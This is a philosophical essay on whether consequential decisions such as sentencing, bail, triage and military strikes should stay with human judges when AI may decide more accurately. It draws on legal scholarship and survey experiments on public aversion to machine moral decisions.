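Most of these points also apply to people. If nobody knows the right sentence, nobody can tell whether judges are choosing it. Judges never learn what the defendants they jailed would have done if released, they rely on proxies such as demeanour, and Chouldechova's arithmetic applies to them too. The legal scholar Vincent Chiao concludes that courts should compare AI with present practice, not with an ideal that no court has reached. *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, a chapter in the same book as Chiao's, replies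 that nobody can tell whether a change is an improvement without knowing what the ideal is.

Without an agreed standard for the right sentence, critics of human judges can't establish that machines would sentence better, so the cost objection is much weaker in sentencing. Defenders of human judges can't appeal to the quality of their sentences either. But critics can still object to noise, the variation between judges in similar cases. If two judges would give the same offender different sentences for the same crime, they can't both be exactly right, and many retributivists think that equally serious crimes deserve equally severe punishment. A court can reduce that inequality before anyone agrees on the right sentence.

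### Better on every measure

Some comparisons don't require an ideal. If a machine does better than people on every plausible measure, we don't have to agree on which measure is right to conclude that it decides better. Decision theorists call this dominance.

Suppose the judges in one court jail 100 people a year who would have stayed out of trouble, and release 20 who go on to offend. A machine that jailed only 60 harmless people and released only 15 offenders would be better, however serious one considered each mistake. A machine that jailed 60 and released 30 would spare 40 harmless people but free ten more offenders, so it would be better only if releasing an offender was less than four times as bad as jailing a harmless person. The estimates that Chouldechova cites for this ratio run from 2.6 to more than 15, so they don't settle the matter. People who disagree about the ratio could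 still all choose the machine if they each put it below four.

It is harder for a program to be better than judges on every measure if equality counts as a separate measure. In the example of the two groups, suppose judges jail 40% of non-reoffenders in both groups and release 40% of reoffenders. The more accurate program flags 10% of non-reoffenders in one group and 2.5% in the other, and misses 10% of reoffenders. Using it would make wrongful detention much rarer in both groups and let fewer reoffenders go free. But only the judges have equal false positive rates, so strictly speaking the program isn't better on every measure. Keeping the judges for the sake of equality would mean accepting more wrongful detentions in both groups, and I doubt many people would do that.

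The dominance reply therefore works when people can agree on which measures are plausible, the machine is at least as good on all of them and better on some, and the data behind each comparison are sound. Driving on city streets comes closest to meeting these conditions, since Waymo's cars have fewer crashes of nearly every kind and injure fewer pedestrians and fewer passengers. Bail is a weaker case, because the New York program's advantage depends partly on what jailed defendants would have done if released.

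The reply fails for organ allocation whenever one priority rule saves more lives and another saves more years of life. It usually fails for sentencing too. Ryberg expects competing algorithms to stay close to current practice and to differ only slightly, with each harsher on some offenders, and the same is likely true of an algorithm and a judge. The imaginary machine that gave every offender an extra year in prison didn't dominate the judges either, because it imposed more undeserved prison time.

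The list of measures may also be incomplete. The health program might have beaten doctors on every measure of spending, and nobody would have noticed the harm to Black patients without measuring illness too. Critics who rely on dominance should therefore let people who expect to be worse off under the machine add measures before the comparison begins.

Even a sound result of this kind concerns totals, not each person. If judges wrongly jail 100 people and a machine wrongly jails 60, some of those 60 may be people a judge would have released. They have a real complaint, but so do the 100 whom the judges wrongly jail, and a defendant who didn't know how either would decide his case would have good reason to choose the machine.

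## Is what a human decision preserves only symbolic?

A defendant may have good reason to choose a machine, because it wrongly jails fewer people, and still want to appear before a judge. Critics reply that a rule guaranteeing every defendant a judge has only symbolic value. They argue that the rule expresses respect, but that other people lose their liberty or their lives because of it.

Flint, Michigan, made a trade of this kind in 2018. According to *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020), pressure from residents led the city to give up a machine-learning tool that was highly effective at finding defective water pipes and go back to human judgement, which had a far lower hit rate. Some households presumably kept defective pipes for longer as a result, whatever residents gained from the change.

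### A convention that costs lives

The charge gets its best support from a dispute about what money should be able to buy. Brennan and Jaworski (2015), in *Markets without Symbolic Limits*, answer people who oppose a market in kidneys, say, because of what it would express. Such people may think that selling a thing treats it as a mere tool, that a sale signals disrespect whatever the seller feels, or that money makes a relationship cold. The two philosophers call these semiotic objections, and reply roughly as follows:

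1. What an act expresses usually depends on convention, as the meaning of a word does.
2. Some conventions do harm, or stop people from doing good.
3. If the only objection to a useful practice is what it expresses, people should change the convention. If they can't change it, they may defy it.

A summary on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians illustrates this with an imaginary law of physics under which an infant dies whenever anyone says "I respect you as an end in yourself!" Everyone would have to stop saying it, however sincerely they meant it, and find another way to show respect. The summary adds that people once had a similar aversion to life insurance, because it seemed to profit from death, but got over it.

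A critic of reserved decisions can apply the same argument to a court hearing. If the hearing's only advantage is that people in our culture see it as respectful, and people die because of it, we should learn to see respect in a careful program instead. That may not be hard. Huq suggests that what strikes us as dehumanizing may seem sensible to our children, and mentions Woebot, a therapy program that users find easier to talk to because they don't feel judged.

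But Brennan and Jaworski limit their conclusion to cases where no other objection remains. They could stipulate this for kidneys by imagining a market without exploitation or misallocation. With human decisions, people dispute whether any other objection remains, so a critic who borrows the argument has to show separately that judges provide only a symbol.

The argument also treats disrespect as a matter of convention, and Layman (2016), in *Expressive Objections to Markets*, denies that it always is. Layman agrees that a bare symbol carries little moral weight. But someone who tells a cruel joke about their mother disrespects her, even in a culture that sees such cruelty as noble independence, because the act embodies the wrong attitude towards her. Similarly, a judge who decided a case by coin toss to get home early would disrespect the defendant in any culture. Jonker reports a related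 view from Booth, that people who accept a market price communicate that they accept the comparison it implies, whatever the local conventions.

Whether delegation embodies disrespect seems to depend on why a government delegates. A government that automates benefit claims to save on salaries, knowing that claimants will do worse, treats them as not worth the money. That accusation is much harder to make if a government adopts a program because the program wrongly jails fewer people. So Layman's distinction allows the objection to stand, but supports it least in cases where AI judges better.

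### Huq's search for a justification

Huq considered four possible grounds for a right against the state to a human decision, and concluded that none justifies a general right.

Huq thinks machines will often make fewer errors than people on tasks that both can do, which weakens the most obvious reason for reserving decisions for humans, accuracy. American law requires an acceptable error rate across many cases, not a correct answer in each. Human judges also vary. Once the federal sentencing guidelines became advisory, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, and nearly doubled in some places. Defenders who accept the "even if" clause have already conceded the argument from accuracy.

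Huq next considers the interests of the person affected. People may value taking part in a decision whether or not it changes the result. But most defendants take part through a lawyer, and a courtroom may be about as baffling as an algorithm to someone without legal training. A hearing can also humiliate people, because a powerful stranger discusses their faults in public, may take only a few minutes to rank them, and may dislike them. Huq thinks a machine could protect dignity better in many cases, and that the remaining demand for human review "might seem little more than an aesthetic preference".

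People also want to correct mistakes. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. A conscientious official looked into the result and found the error. Huq points out that if everyone in Taylor's position could appeal to a human, people whom the machine refused correctly would appeal too.

Suppose a program refuses 200 claimants, ten of them wrongly, and they all appeal. A reviewer who is right nine times out of ten will correct nine of the ten wrongful refusals but also grant benefits to 19 of the 190 ineligible claimants, so mistakes rise from ten to 20. Huq would rather repair the data and the program for everybody, which is sensible. But whether the appeal is worth having also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If leaving an eligible woman without housing is more than about twice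 as bad as helping someone ineligible, the reviewer does more good than harm.

The third ground is the quality of the state's own conduct. People may expect the state to make reasoned decisions and to treat them as individuals. Huq replies that officials often act without giving reasons, as the Supreme Court does when it declines to hear an appeal, and that a program's designers put their reasons into it beforehand. As for individual treatment, states already rely on population statistics when they require seat belts and vaccines, so Huq sees no obvious objection to using such statistics to predict a defendant's behaviour.

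Establishing guilt is different. Suppose a laptop's screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, guesses that it is blue now, and a friend walking past sees that it is. Both are right, but only the friend's belief depends on what the screen is showing. Punishing people on statistical evidence like the owner's won't deter crime, because the evidence would be the same whatever they did. Huq accepts this but doubts that it supports a general right to a human decision. He points out that machines can use individual evidence, that people can use statistics, and that governments mostly use machine learning to predict.

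Human decisions may also have good effects on the wider system. Requiring a person to approve each drone strike might reduce the number of strikes, and human discretion can help the law adapt. Huq takes these effects seriously but thinks an individual right is a poor way to secure them, because it depends on who happens to invoke it.

Huq tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. At a minimum, the machine must not rely on flawed training data and must perform to the industry's usual standards. The right would also incorporate due process, privacy and equality, though Huq leaves the details to later work. This right would give Taylor grounds to challenge the faulty system, and repairing the system would help other people with the same error in their records.

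Huq also says that machines should not make ethical decisions, so critics of reserving moral decisions for humans can't simply cite Huq as an ally. But Huq's reason is that machines can't make these decisions well, at least "until it is possible to settle morals by machine". That reason disappears if we assume that AI judges better than humans, and Huq has already rejected most of the other reasons.

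Two of those rejections look incomplete. The legal theorist T.R.S. Allan argued that the law's moral claim to people's allegiance depends on their taking part as responsible, equal citizens. Huq isn't persuaded, but admits in a footnote that he is unsure he has a complete response. Huq also says that a hope for mercy can't support a right to a human decision, because nobody is entitled to mercy. But a prisoner with no right to a pardon can still have a right to have the petition read by someone with the power to pardon.

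### A right that failed on its own terms

In *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026), the Oxford law professor Adams-Prassl asks whether Europe's version of the right, Article 22 of the GDPR, has done what its supporters wanted. After considering motives ranging from accuracy to dignity, Adams-Prassl concludes that the right "has failed on all counts". If so, critics can say that the public is paying for human decisions that only symbolize dignity.

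*Should we ban automated decisions?*, an outline for an earlier talk by Adams-Prassl (2025), gives some of the reasons. Courts and regulators disagree about when a decision is solely automated, and human intervention can prove "downright counterproductive". In Oxford Faculty of Law's *The algorithmic boss*, Adams-Prassl says that having a human in the loop "doesn't necessarily protect us from bias or error". He would rather involve people in designing a system, hearing challenges to its decisions, and reviewing its overall effects.

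Adams-Prassl argues against one broad rule for everything from consumer finance to healthcare. He would still allow lawmakers to ban the automation of particular decisions, such as firing someone, and the EU's Platform Work Directive already requires a human to make any decision to terminate a platform worker's account. His conclusion therefore counts against a general right, but someone who wants to reserve a few grave decisions for humans could accept it.

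### The same verdict from a person

The best defence of human decisions is Susienka's argument, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), that the person concerned loses something when a machine decides, even if an expert would have reached the same verdict. They lose what Susienka, following the philosopher Stephen Darwall, calls recognition respect, which is the respect people are due simply as human moral agents. A judge shows this respect by understanding what ten years in prison will mean for this defendant, endorsing the sentence as right in this case, and remaining responsible for it afterwards.

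The duty to give recognition comes from particular relationships, such as those between judges and defendants, doctors and patients, or fellow citizens. Susienka thinks AI can't give recognition, and that even if it could, it would lack those relationships. Whether this favours humans unfairly is a separate question. Delegating these decisions also harms the people who do it. Judges who impose a harsh sentence themselves have to keep considering whether the law is just. Citizens who leave such choices to machines may stop feeling responsible for their society.

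Two imaginary courtrooms suggest that recognition respect is more than symbolic. In the first, a judge with a hidden earpiece reads out a program's sentence with every sign of concern. In the second, a judge agonises over the case and then sends the sentence through a terminal, so that the defendant thinks a program chose it. Both courts deceive the defendant, but the first keeps everything a hearing expresses and the second keeps only the judge's care. Anyone who thinks the second defendant received something that the first did not must think that human decisions have more than symbolic value. Critics can deny that care makes any difference to a defendant who never learns of it, and Susienka would find both courtrooms lacking, since a judge should both make the decision and communicate it.

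A more practical difficulty is that legally requiring a judge to decide doesn't ensure that the judge cares. A judge with forty bail cases to hear before lunch may give nobody the attention that Susienka describes. The rule then provides only a chance of recognition, though just as many people die as a result of it.

Susienka also objects that machines judge people by statistics, and that "probability tells us nothing about any individual case". This goes too far. A judge deciding on bail has to predict what the defendant will do, and a 60% risk is a better reason for caution than a 5% risk.

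Susienka concedes that people might sometimes decide that AI is the best option overall, and would not stop someone from having an AI judge if that is what they want. A person whose community has suffered from biased courts might well prefer one. So recognition, as Susienka understands it, is a good that a society may weigh against other goods and that the person concerned may decline. (Susienka lists Huq among the advocates of a right to a human decision, which is odd, since Huq's article argues against one.)

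### Judges who could stand trial

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) defend human judgment because they think those who judge should themselves be open to judgment. A juror who convicts a neighbour could later be tried under the same law. This makes a verdict part of how a community governs itself. A program that can never stand trial takes no part in that, so they suggest that courts will be ready for robot judges when robots are also defendants.

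In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez call this a "deontic reason", meaning one that doesn't depend on results. It would still apply if machines were better "in every utilitarian sense". They also argue that role-reversibility makes mercy possible, and that mercy could not be automated even in principle.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* that role-reversibility serves further ends, which AI judges may be able to achieve in another way. For instance, if the purpose is to discourage harshness, the legislators who write a program's sentencing rules could face punishment under those rules themselves. Human judges may not feel very vulnerable either, since a judge could in theory face trial for stealing food but is unlikely to need to steal it.

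This reply doesn't work against someone who values the equality for its own sake. If only people who share my position may condemn me, a better program can't make up for the lack of that relationship. But someone who holds this view still has to explain why the relationship matters more than the extra people whom human judges wrongly jail.

### Someone to answer for it

Another defence is that someone must be answerable for a grave decision. An essay on Jewish military ethics in Sapir illustrates this with a dilemma from September 2003, when Hamas's leaders met in a Gaza apartment building. Israel could have killed them with a large bomb, but it might also have killed dozens of civilians. The army's chief of staff, Moshe Yaalon, opposed the strike, and the head of the security service, Avi Dichter, thought it justified. The prime minister, Ariel Sharon, called it off. Israel instead fired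 a smaller missile at the top floor, but the meeting was on the first floor, and the leaders escaped.

The essay grants that autonomous weapons might make decisions as reasonable as those of people. It also argues that the legal problem can be solved, since the law could hold the last human decision-maker liable. But people who make such decisions have to explain why they put one value above another, and they can learn from doing so. The essay argues that this moral accounting would disappear if a machine made the decision. It makes an exception for driverless cars, because a driver in a sudden emergency hardly deliberates.

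The argument can't rest on explanations alone, because a language model can now produce them on request. Its explanation may not reveal what caused the decision, but neither did the written reasons of the judges who were more lenient toward the sympathetic general. Being answerable also means facing blame, apologising, and perhaps resigning. An official who approves a weapon can do all of that for the policy of using it. But if a mother asks why her son died, the official can say only that the weapon kills fewer people overall, and she may reasonably feel that nobody has answered her.

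Against this, the philosopher John Danaher has argued that delegating tragic choices can spare people a burden. A doctor with one bed and two dying patients will fail one of them whatever happens, and may live with the choice for years despite having done nothing wrong. If a program chooses, nobody has to live with having made the choice. For Susienka, the doctor's distress may be part of taking the patient seriously. On Danaher's argument, it is also a harm of the human-only rule, in addition to any lives the rule loses. The case for delegation seems strongest where the two options are what Ruth Chang calls on a par, meaning neither is better, because a person then adds little to the decision but may suffer most from making it.

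### What is a human decision worth?

These arguments rest on three different views of human decisions: that they are a means to good outcomes, a good that can be weighed against others, or a constraint that nobody may trade away. These views lead to different conclusions as the harm from reserving decisions for humans changes. Suppose a country makes ten million decisions a year and reserves them all for humans. If the rule causes one death per ten million decisions, one person dies each year, but if it causes one per thousand, 10,000 people die.

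Someone who values human decisions as a means must give up the rule if it causes more deaths than it prevents. But the rule may save lives that the comparison of decisions leaves out. For example, patients who trust a human nurse might go to hospital sooner. If the rule causes one death a year, one such survivor a year would offset it, and no study could detect so small an effect. If it causes 10,000, there would have to be 10,000 such survivors a year, and hospitals should be able to detect them. This defense of the rule therefore depends on evidence, as does Susienka's prediction that citizens will stop feeling responsible.

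Recognition respect is better understood as a good to weigh against others. Suppose the country is willing to spend $10 million to prevent one death. The human-only rule then costs $1 per decision at the low price and $10,000 at the high one. If only one hearing in five provides real recognition, each instance of it costs $5 or $50,000. It is worth paying $5 to have a judge take a long prison sentence seriously, but $50,000 is a lot to pay for the same attention at a routine bail hearing. Anyone who defends the rule this way must accept that above some price, the machine should decide.

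It also matters who bears the added risk. In triage, the patients who receive recognition also bear that risk, so a hospital could ask them whether they want the exchange. In a bail case, the defendant receives the recognition, but a wrongly released defendant may kill a stranger. That exchange is much harder to justify as a weighing of goods.

A constraint can hold in both cases, but its defender must then accept 10,000 deaths a year. This isn't absurd in itself. Most people think a surgeon may not kill one patient to give organs to five others, or even ten. If a machine's verdict really wrongs a defendant, perhaps a court may not wrong him to save strangers either.

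The case for a constraint is weaker in triage, because the constraint would protect patients from a machine at the risk of their own lives. A patient who would rather live could waive that protection. A defender of the constraint might answer that it protects the dignity of doctors or citizens, which the patient can't waive, but then patients would die to protect other people's dignity.

Many defenders will want to keep the rule at one life lost per ten million and drop it at one per thousand. They can hold that a constraint stops applying once the loss of life is large enough, but they then have to say roughly where that happens. They can no longer dismiss the cost objection by saying that nothing outweighs the value of human decisions.

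If Brennan and Jaworski are right, purely symbolic value is a weaker reason than any of these for reserving decisions for humans, because society can find another way to express the same respect. The review of *Markets without Limits* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes their test as a matter of asking what benefits people forgo by keeping a code of meaning. Changing what millions of people regard as respectful takes effort, so a country might reasonably keep a convention that causes one death a year, but hardly one that causes 10,000.

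For triage, the price may lie between these extremes. In their review, Ashour and colleagues projected that software would miss 12 to 38 fewer critical illnesses per 10,000 emergency visits than conventional triage. Nobody knows how many of those patients would die if their illness were missed. If one in a hundred would, and if the hospital could get the benefit only by letting the software decide, the human-only rule would cause 120 to 380 more deaths per ten million visits. At $10 million a life, that is $120 to $380 a visit, and patients could reasonably disagree about whether having a person decide is worth that much.

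## Why do people object to machines making moral decisions, and is the objection evidence?

Most people would say that a machine should not decide whether someone gets parole. Critics of reserving such decisions for humans tend to see this objection as a prejudice that leads to deaths. Defenders can reply that when so many people think something is wrong, they may have noticed a real problem. Knowing what people object to and what would change their minds helps us judge between the two views.

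### Nine studies of driving, parole, surgery and war

The best-known experiments are in Bigman and Gray's 2018 paper *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, which reported nine studies of online participants, nearly all from the United States and Canada. In the first six, each participant read about one decision-maker, either human or machine, and rated whether it was appropriate for it to make such decisions, whether it should be the one to make them, and whether it should be forbidden from making them. These ratings were combined into a score from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning more acceptable.

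| Decision | Result that participants read about | Machine | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices on the road | none | 2.80 | 4.33 |
| Parole | none | 1.80 | 3.42 |
| Risky surgery on a child | the child dies | 1.91 | 2.81 |
| Drone strike on a terrorist | he escapes and four children die | 1.69 | 2.97 |
| The same strike | failure for half the participants, success for the rest | 1.90 | 3.53 |
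| The same surgery | the child recovers | 2.71 | 3.43 |

Some of the scenarios favoured the human. The parole description mentioned the prisoner's remorse and the victims' emotional testimony, which few people would expect a supercomputer to appreciate. In the first surgery and drone studies, participants read that the machine was "totally lacking in emotional compassion" and that the doctor or colonel had a lot of it. When Bigman and Gray reran the drone study without those descriptions, the gap between colonel and machine shrank only a little, from 1.28 points to 1.12.

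Good results didn't remove the gap either. When the strike killed the terrorist and only slightly injured a few bystanders, participants thought better of both the colonel and the machine. In the surgery studies, the machine that cured the boy scored 2.71, slightly less than the doctor whose decision killed him. The two studies described the decision-makers differently, however.

A single success doesn't show that a machine judges well, since a reckless decision can turn out fine, so this finding doesn't prove that people object even if AI judges better. Only the ninth study gave participants each decision-maker's success rate, and it produced two rather different results.

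In one version, participants had to choose between the doctor and the machine. When both had a 75% success rate, only 7% chose the machine. When the machine's success rate was 95% and the doctor's was 75%, 72% chose the machine. The other 28% preferred the doctor, even though that choice would lead to 20 more bad outcomes in every 100 cases.

In the other version, each participant rated just one decision-maker, having read that doctors on average succeed 75% of the time. The success rate made no significant difference to the ratings. A machine that was right 95% of the time scored 2.63, and a doctor who was right 75% of the time scored 2.94, a gap just short of statistical significance. Participants had the figures to see that the machine was better, but most seem to have used them only when the alternative was presented alongside. An opinion poll that asks whether a computer should decide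 about surgery is more like this version, so it will probably overstate how many people would stand by the objection once they knew it meant a lower success rate.

### What people think machines lack

Bigman and Gray propose that people object because they think moral decisions require a complete mind. They asked participants to rate decision-makers on two mental capacities, agency (thinking, planning, communicating) and experience (feeling pain, fear or compassion). In the parole study, the human committee scored 3.88 for agency and 3.70 for experience. The supercomputer scored 2.73 and 1.20, so participants thought it could reason to some extent but could hardly feel.

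They then estimated how much of the gap in acceptability was associated with the gap in perceived mind. Taking perceived mind into account cut the acceptability gap by 60% for parole. In the studies of surgery and of the failed strike, the remaining gap was not statistically significant. This kind of analysis can't show cause and effect, however, because someone who dislikes the idea of a machine judge may also give it a low rating for intelligence.

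In the eighth study, Bigman and Gray tried to change perceived mind directly. Some participants heard the surgical computer describe its emotions in an expressive voice, and others heard it say in a flat voice that it had none. The expressive voice raised the machine's score for experience from 1.14 to 1.95, which is still very low. Its acceptability rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, a difference that chance could easily explain. Bigman and Gray suspect that people found a computer with feelings eerie. Perceived mind did affect acceptability in a further experiment, which involved a human instead of a machine. Participants thought it less acceptable for a colonel to decide on a drone strike if the description gave him little capacity for feeling (2.76, against 3.24) or for thought (2.71, against 3.27).

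*Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs Because of Algorithms' Consequentialist Decision Strategies* (Dietvorst and Bartels, 2021) offers an explanation that depends less on minds. Dietvorst and Bartels found that people expect an algorithm to maximise some measured outcome and think this is the wrong way to make a moral trade-off. For example, someone who believes that a doctor must never lie to a patient will not want a decision-maker that lies whenever lying leads to a slightly better overall outcome. People also objected to human employees whom a company had trained to maximise outcomes, which suggests that the method bothers them at least as much as the machine.

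### Giving the advice or applying the rule

If people mainly object to a machine making the final decision, they should object less when it only advises. In Bigman and Gray's seventh study, 100 participants chose who should decide about the boy's surgery. Four chose the machine, 32 chose the doctor alone, and 64 chose the doctor with advice from the machine.

More recently, in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Gray and colleagues (2025) found that Americans rated GPT-4o's ethical advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than that of The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column. This doesn't contradict the earlier studies, because people can ignore advice, unlike a parole decision. But it makes it less likely that the aversion comes from people finding machines' moral reasoning crude.

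People also object less to machines that apply moral rules than to machines that make them. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments, mostly about companies that wanted to keep forced labour and other abuses out of their supply chains. Either an AI or an executive checked that the company was following the rules. Participants were somewhat more willing to buy running shoes when the AI did the checking (4.88 on a seven-point scale, against 4.53), and the result held for milk and T-shirts. The difference was larger in a study of a bank (5.24 against 4.21).

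The reason seems to be that participants suspected the executive's motives. They read that executives' pay depended on profits, and they thought the human at the bank was much more likely than the AI to have ulterior motives. In the fourth experiment, Nyilasy and colleagues tried to remove this advantage by telling some participants that the checker, human or AI, had previously put money before ethics. Both became less popular, but the AI kept its small lead. The researchers had predicted that the lead would disappear, so that experiment does not confirm their explanation, though participants still suspected the human more.

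The last experiment compared the two jobs directly. Participants answered on a slider from 0 (a human would produce more ethical results) to 100 (an AI would). The average was 46.9 for applying rules that the company had already adopted and 34.5 for deciding what the rules should be. The first average is close enough to 50 to count as indifference, so it indicates acceptance of AI rather than a preference for it. Of those asked about making the rules, 52% explained their answer by saying that moral questions need a human, compared with 33% of those asked about applying them.

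This is close to the division discussed for bail and organ allocation, in which people set the rule and a machine applies it. The public seems more willing to accept that arrangement than Bigman and Gray's parole study suggests. But checking a supplier's records is very different from sentencing, and the scenarios gave the human an obvious reason to cheat.

### A hundred uses of AI

Bigman and Gray acknowledged that they had not compared moral decisions with other kinds, so they couldn't tell whether people object to machines making moral decisions or to machines making important ones. A later survey helps with this. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) had 589 American adults rate uses of AI from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Each person rated 12 of 100 uses and ticked which of five descriptions applied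 to each: risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability.

| Use of AI | Acceptability | Risky | Unnatural | Reduces accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal sentencing without human review | 1.85 | 91% | 50% | 62% |
| Passenger planes without human pilots | 1.94 | 93% | 58% | 51% |
| Asylum and immigration cases | 2.42 | 77% | 46% | 72% |
| Judging small claims | 2.64 | 68% | 50% | 67% |
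| A car with no human on board | 3.43 | 94% | 28% | 38% |
| Emergency department triage | 3.75 | 68% | 38% | 46% |

Flying a plane is mostly a matter of skill, but people disliked a pilotless airliner almost as much as a machine passing sentence. They were even more opposed to a robot delivering a baby (1.75). Much of the aversion therefore seems to have little to do with morality. People don't want to depend on a machine when something could go badly wrong.

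Fear of harm doesn't fully explain the objection, though. Participants were about as likely to call a driverless car risky as to call machine sentencing risky, but they found the car far more acceptable. They were much more likely to call machine sentencing unnatural, dishonest or bad for accountability. Across the 100 uses, Eriksson and colleagues could predict 91% of the variation in average acceptability from the five descriptions, but only 70% from risk and benefit alone.

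The 91% doesn't show that people reason from these qualities to a verdict, because somebody who already dislikes a use may tick every bad description on the list. To reduce this problem, the researchers gave equal weight to the descriptions ticked by people who accepted a use and by people who rejected it. The predictions then explained 47% of the variation, which is still a good deal. Wording also matters, since the sentencing item ruled out human review and the triage item didn't. Some participants may therefore have pictured a nurse checking the triage result.

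### Who gets the blame

Whether a machine should make a decision is a separate question from how harshly to judge it afterwards, and the studies of blame conflict. Some suggest that people judge machines more harshly than humans. *Robophobia* (2022), by the law professor Andrew Keane Woods, describes a survey in which judges assigned more responsibility to autonomous vehicles than to human-driven cars for the same conduct, and awarded the victims higher damages. Woods also cites experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people lost nearly all confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, but forgave a human more easily.

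However, people sometimes judge machines less harshly than humans. In *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) asked participants about scenarios in which a car killed a pedestrian while a person or a machine was driving and the other could step in. If only one of them had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. If both had, they blamed the machine less than the person. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, Bigman and colleagues (2023) found that when a company's hiring process discriminated against women, people were less outraged and less willing to hold the company legally liable if an algorithm was responsible rather than a person.

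Several differences between the designs could explain the conflict. The judges compared two crashes, each with a single driver to hold responsible. The shared car had two drivers, so participants could blame the human one. The judges were also setting damages, and may have assumed that a manufacturer would pay and could afford to. The experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues measured confidence in what the algorithm would do next. People can sensibly trust a program less after a mistake it is likely to repeat, without thinking that it deserves blame.

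People's reactions also depend on the kind of wrong, because a crash suggests incompetence while discrimination suggests a motive. Bigman and colleagues found that people attribute less prejudice to an algorithm than to a human recruiter, and Nyilasy and colleagues' participants likewise doubted that an AI would have ulterior motives. This belief can make people trust a machine as an inspector, but it can also make them less outraged when the machine treats someone unjustly.

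A perceived lack of mind might explain why people would forbid a machine to decide but blame it less when it does. If they think it can't understand what it is doing, they have reason both to keep it from deciding and not to resent it. Critics of delegation worry about the practical effect of this weaker outrage. A woman rejected by a biased program is no better off than one rejected by a biased manager, but fewer people may demand that the company put it right. That is a good argument for audits and clear liability, but it doesn't show that a manager should make the decision.

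### Woods on "robophobia"

Woods thinks that people's bias against machine decision-makers mainly harms people. He grants that robots may deserve fair treatment for their own sake but sets the question aside. His interest is in the patients, defendants and road users who get a worse decision because others insisted on a human. He divides the bias into five types:

- We hold machines to higher standards of performance, often perfection.
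- We demand fuller explanations from them, though human judges regularly issue orders without giving reasons.
- We judge their mistakes more harshly.
- We trust them less to begin with, and lose that trust faster.
- We insist on human involvement for its own sake.

Woods's shorter essay, *Our Robophobia* (2020), compares this attitude to refusing the measles vaccine. A vaccine carries some risk, but that risk has to be weighed against the risk of measles, and refusing also endangers other people's children. Woods accepts a patient's choice of a warm but less accurate human surgeon, since the patient bears most of the consequences, but he objects to a law that keeps safer cars off the road, because it endangers other people too. In the longer article he imagines a man called Alfred, who chooses a human doctor for his child, ignores his bank's lending algorithm at work, and drives himself because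 he overrates his own driving and distrusts self-driving cars. Each choice feels personal to Alfred, but together they harm his child, the bank's stakeholders and other road users.

The comparison with vaccines works well for the first type of bias, because it is hard to justify rejecting the better of two decision-makers for being imperfect when both face the same test. It works less well for the fifth. Woods treats the wish for a human in the process as "prima facie evidence" of bias, but someone who wants a human judge because a judge can answer for the sentence has given a reason, and may not have misjudged the odds. Woods openly rejects the idea of a right to have humans do certain tasks, and his argument depends on that rejection being correct.

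Woods also concedes more than his title suggests. He accepts that people may reasonably resist a machine that is safer overall if it shifts harm onto a disadvantaged group or gives its maker too much power. He cites research showing that people sometimes trust algorithms too much. He also says that an algorithm is the wrong choice when we don't want to be explicit about the goal, perhaps because we don't know what it is, a condition that much of sentencing meets.

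His remedies follow from calling the bias an error of judgement:

- **Change the default.** Courts would use a bail algorithm unless someone showed a good reason not to, and licensing offices would issue licences to robot drivers automatically while humans had to apply.
- **Design machines that people find easier to accept.** They might behave in more human ways, or give users some small control.
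- **Educate the public.** A news story about a self-driving crash could say how many crashes human drivers had over the same period.
- **Take people out of the process** where a mixture of human and machine does worse than either alone.

Bigman and Gray's results favour education. Participants chose the better machine when they saw its success rate next to the doctor's, which is roughly what Woods asks of newspapers. Giving the machine an expressive voice achieved very little. Making a machine more likeable to win trust is also a problem, because the method would work just as well for a bad machine. Changing the default forces opponents of the machine to make their case, which may be healthy. But because few people will take the trouble to object, it could also bring in a practice that most of them reject.

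### Is the aversion evidence?

Many people find it wrong for a machine to decide on parole, and philosophers often treat a widely shared moral intuition as some evidence for what it says. A debunking argument tries to show that an intuition isn't evidence by explaining where it comes from. If people would feel the same whether or not it was wrong to let machines decide, their feeling is no evidence that it is wrong. Critics can offer two such explanations, neither of which has anything to do with the moral merits. People may dislike machine decisions because they aren't used to them, or they may be reacting to whether something seems to have a mind.

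The first explanation has only modest support. In Eriksson and colleagues' survey, people with more experience of AI found its uses more acceptable, but the correlation was 0.22, so experience accounted for only about 5% of the differences between people. The link between using a particular application and accepting it was usually stronger. However, people who approve of something are also more likely to try it, and the survey can't separate the two effects. Almost nobody has experienced machine sentencing, so the survey can't show how people would feel after ten years of it. Familiarity can also reduce acceptance. In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people turned against an algorithm because they had watched it make mistakes.

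The second explanation fits the data better, but it doesn't obviously discredit the objection. Suppose people object because they think the machine can't grasp what prison would mean to the prisoner. Philosophers give this as one reason for wanting a human judge, and an intuition that tracks a moral reason is credible. So the first reply to the debunking argument is that people may be responding to something machines really lack.

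Two findings support this reply. Participants gave lower ratings to the unfeeling colonel, and Dietvorst and Bartels's participants objected to employees who only maximised outcomes. People were responding to features that humans can have too, which is also evidence against the view that the aversion is simple favouritism towards humans. They may also have been right about some machines, since the language models that Katz and Zamir tested in 2026 largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, which is similar to the rigidity people expected.

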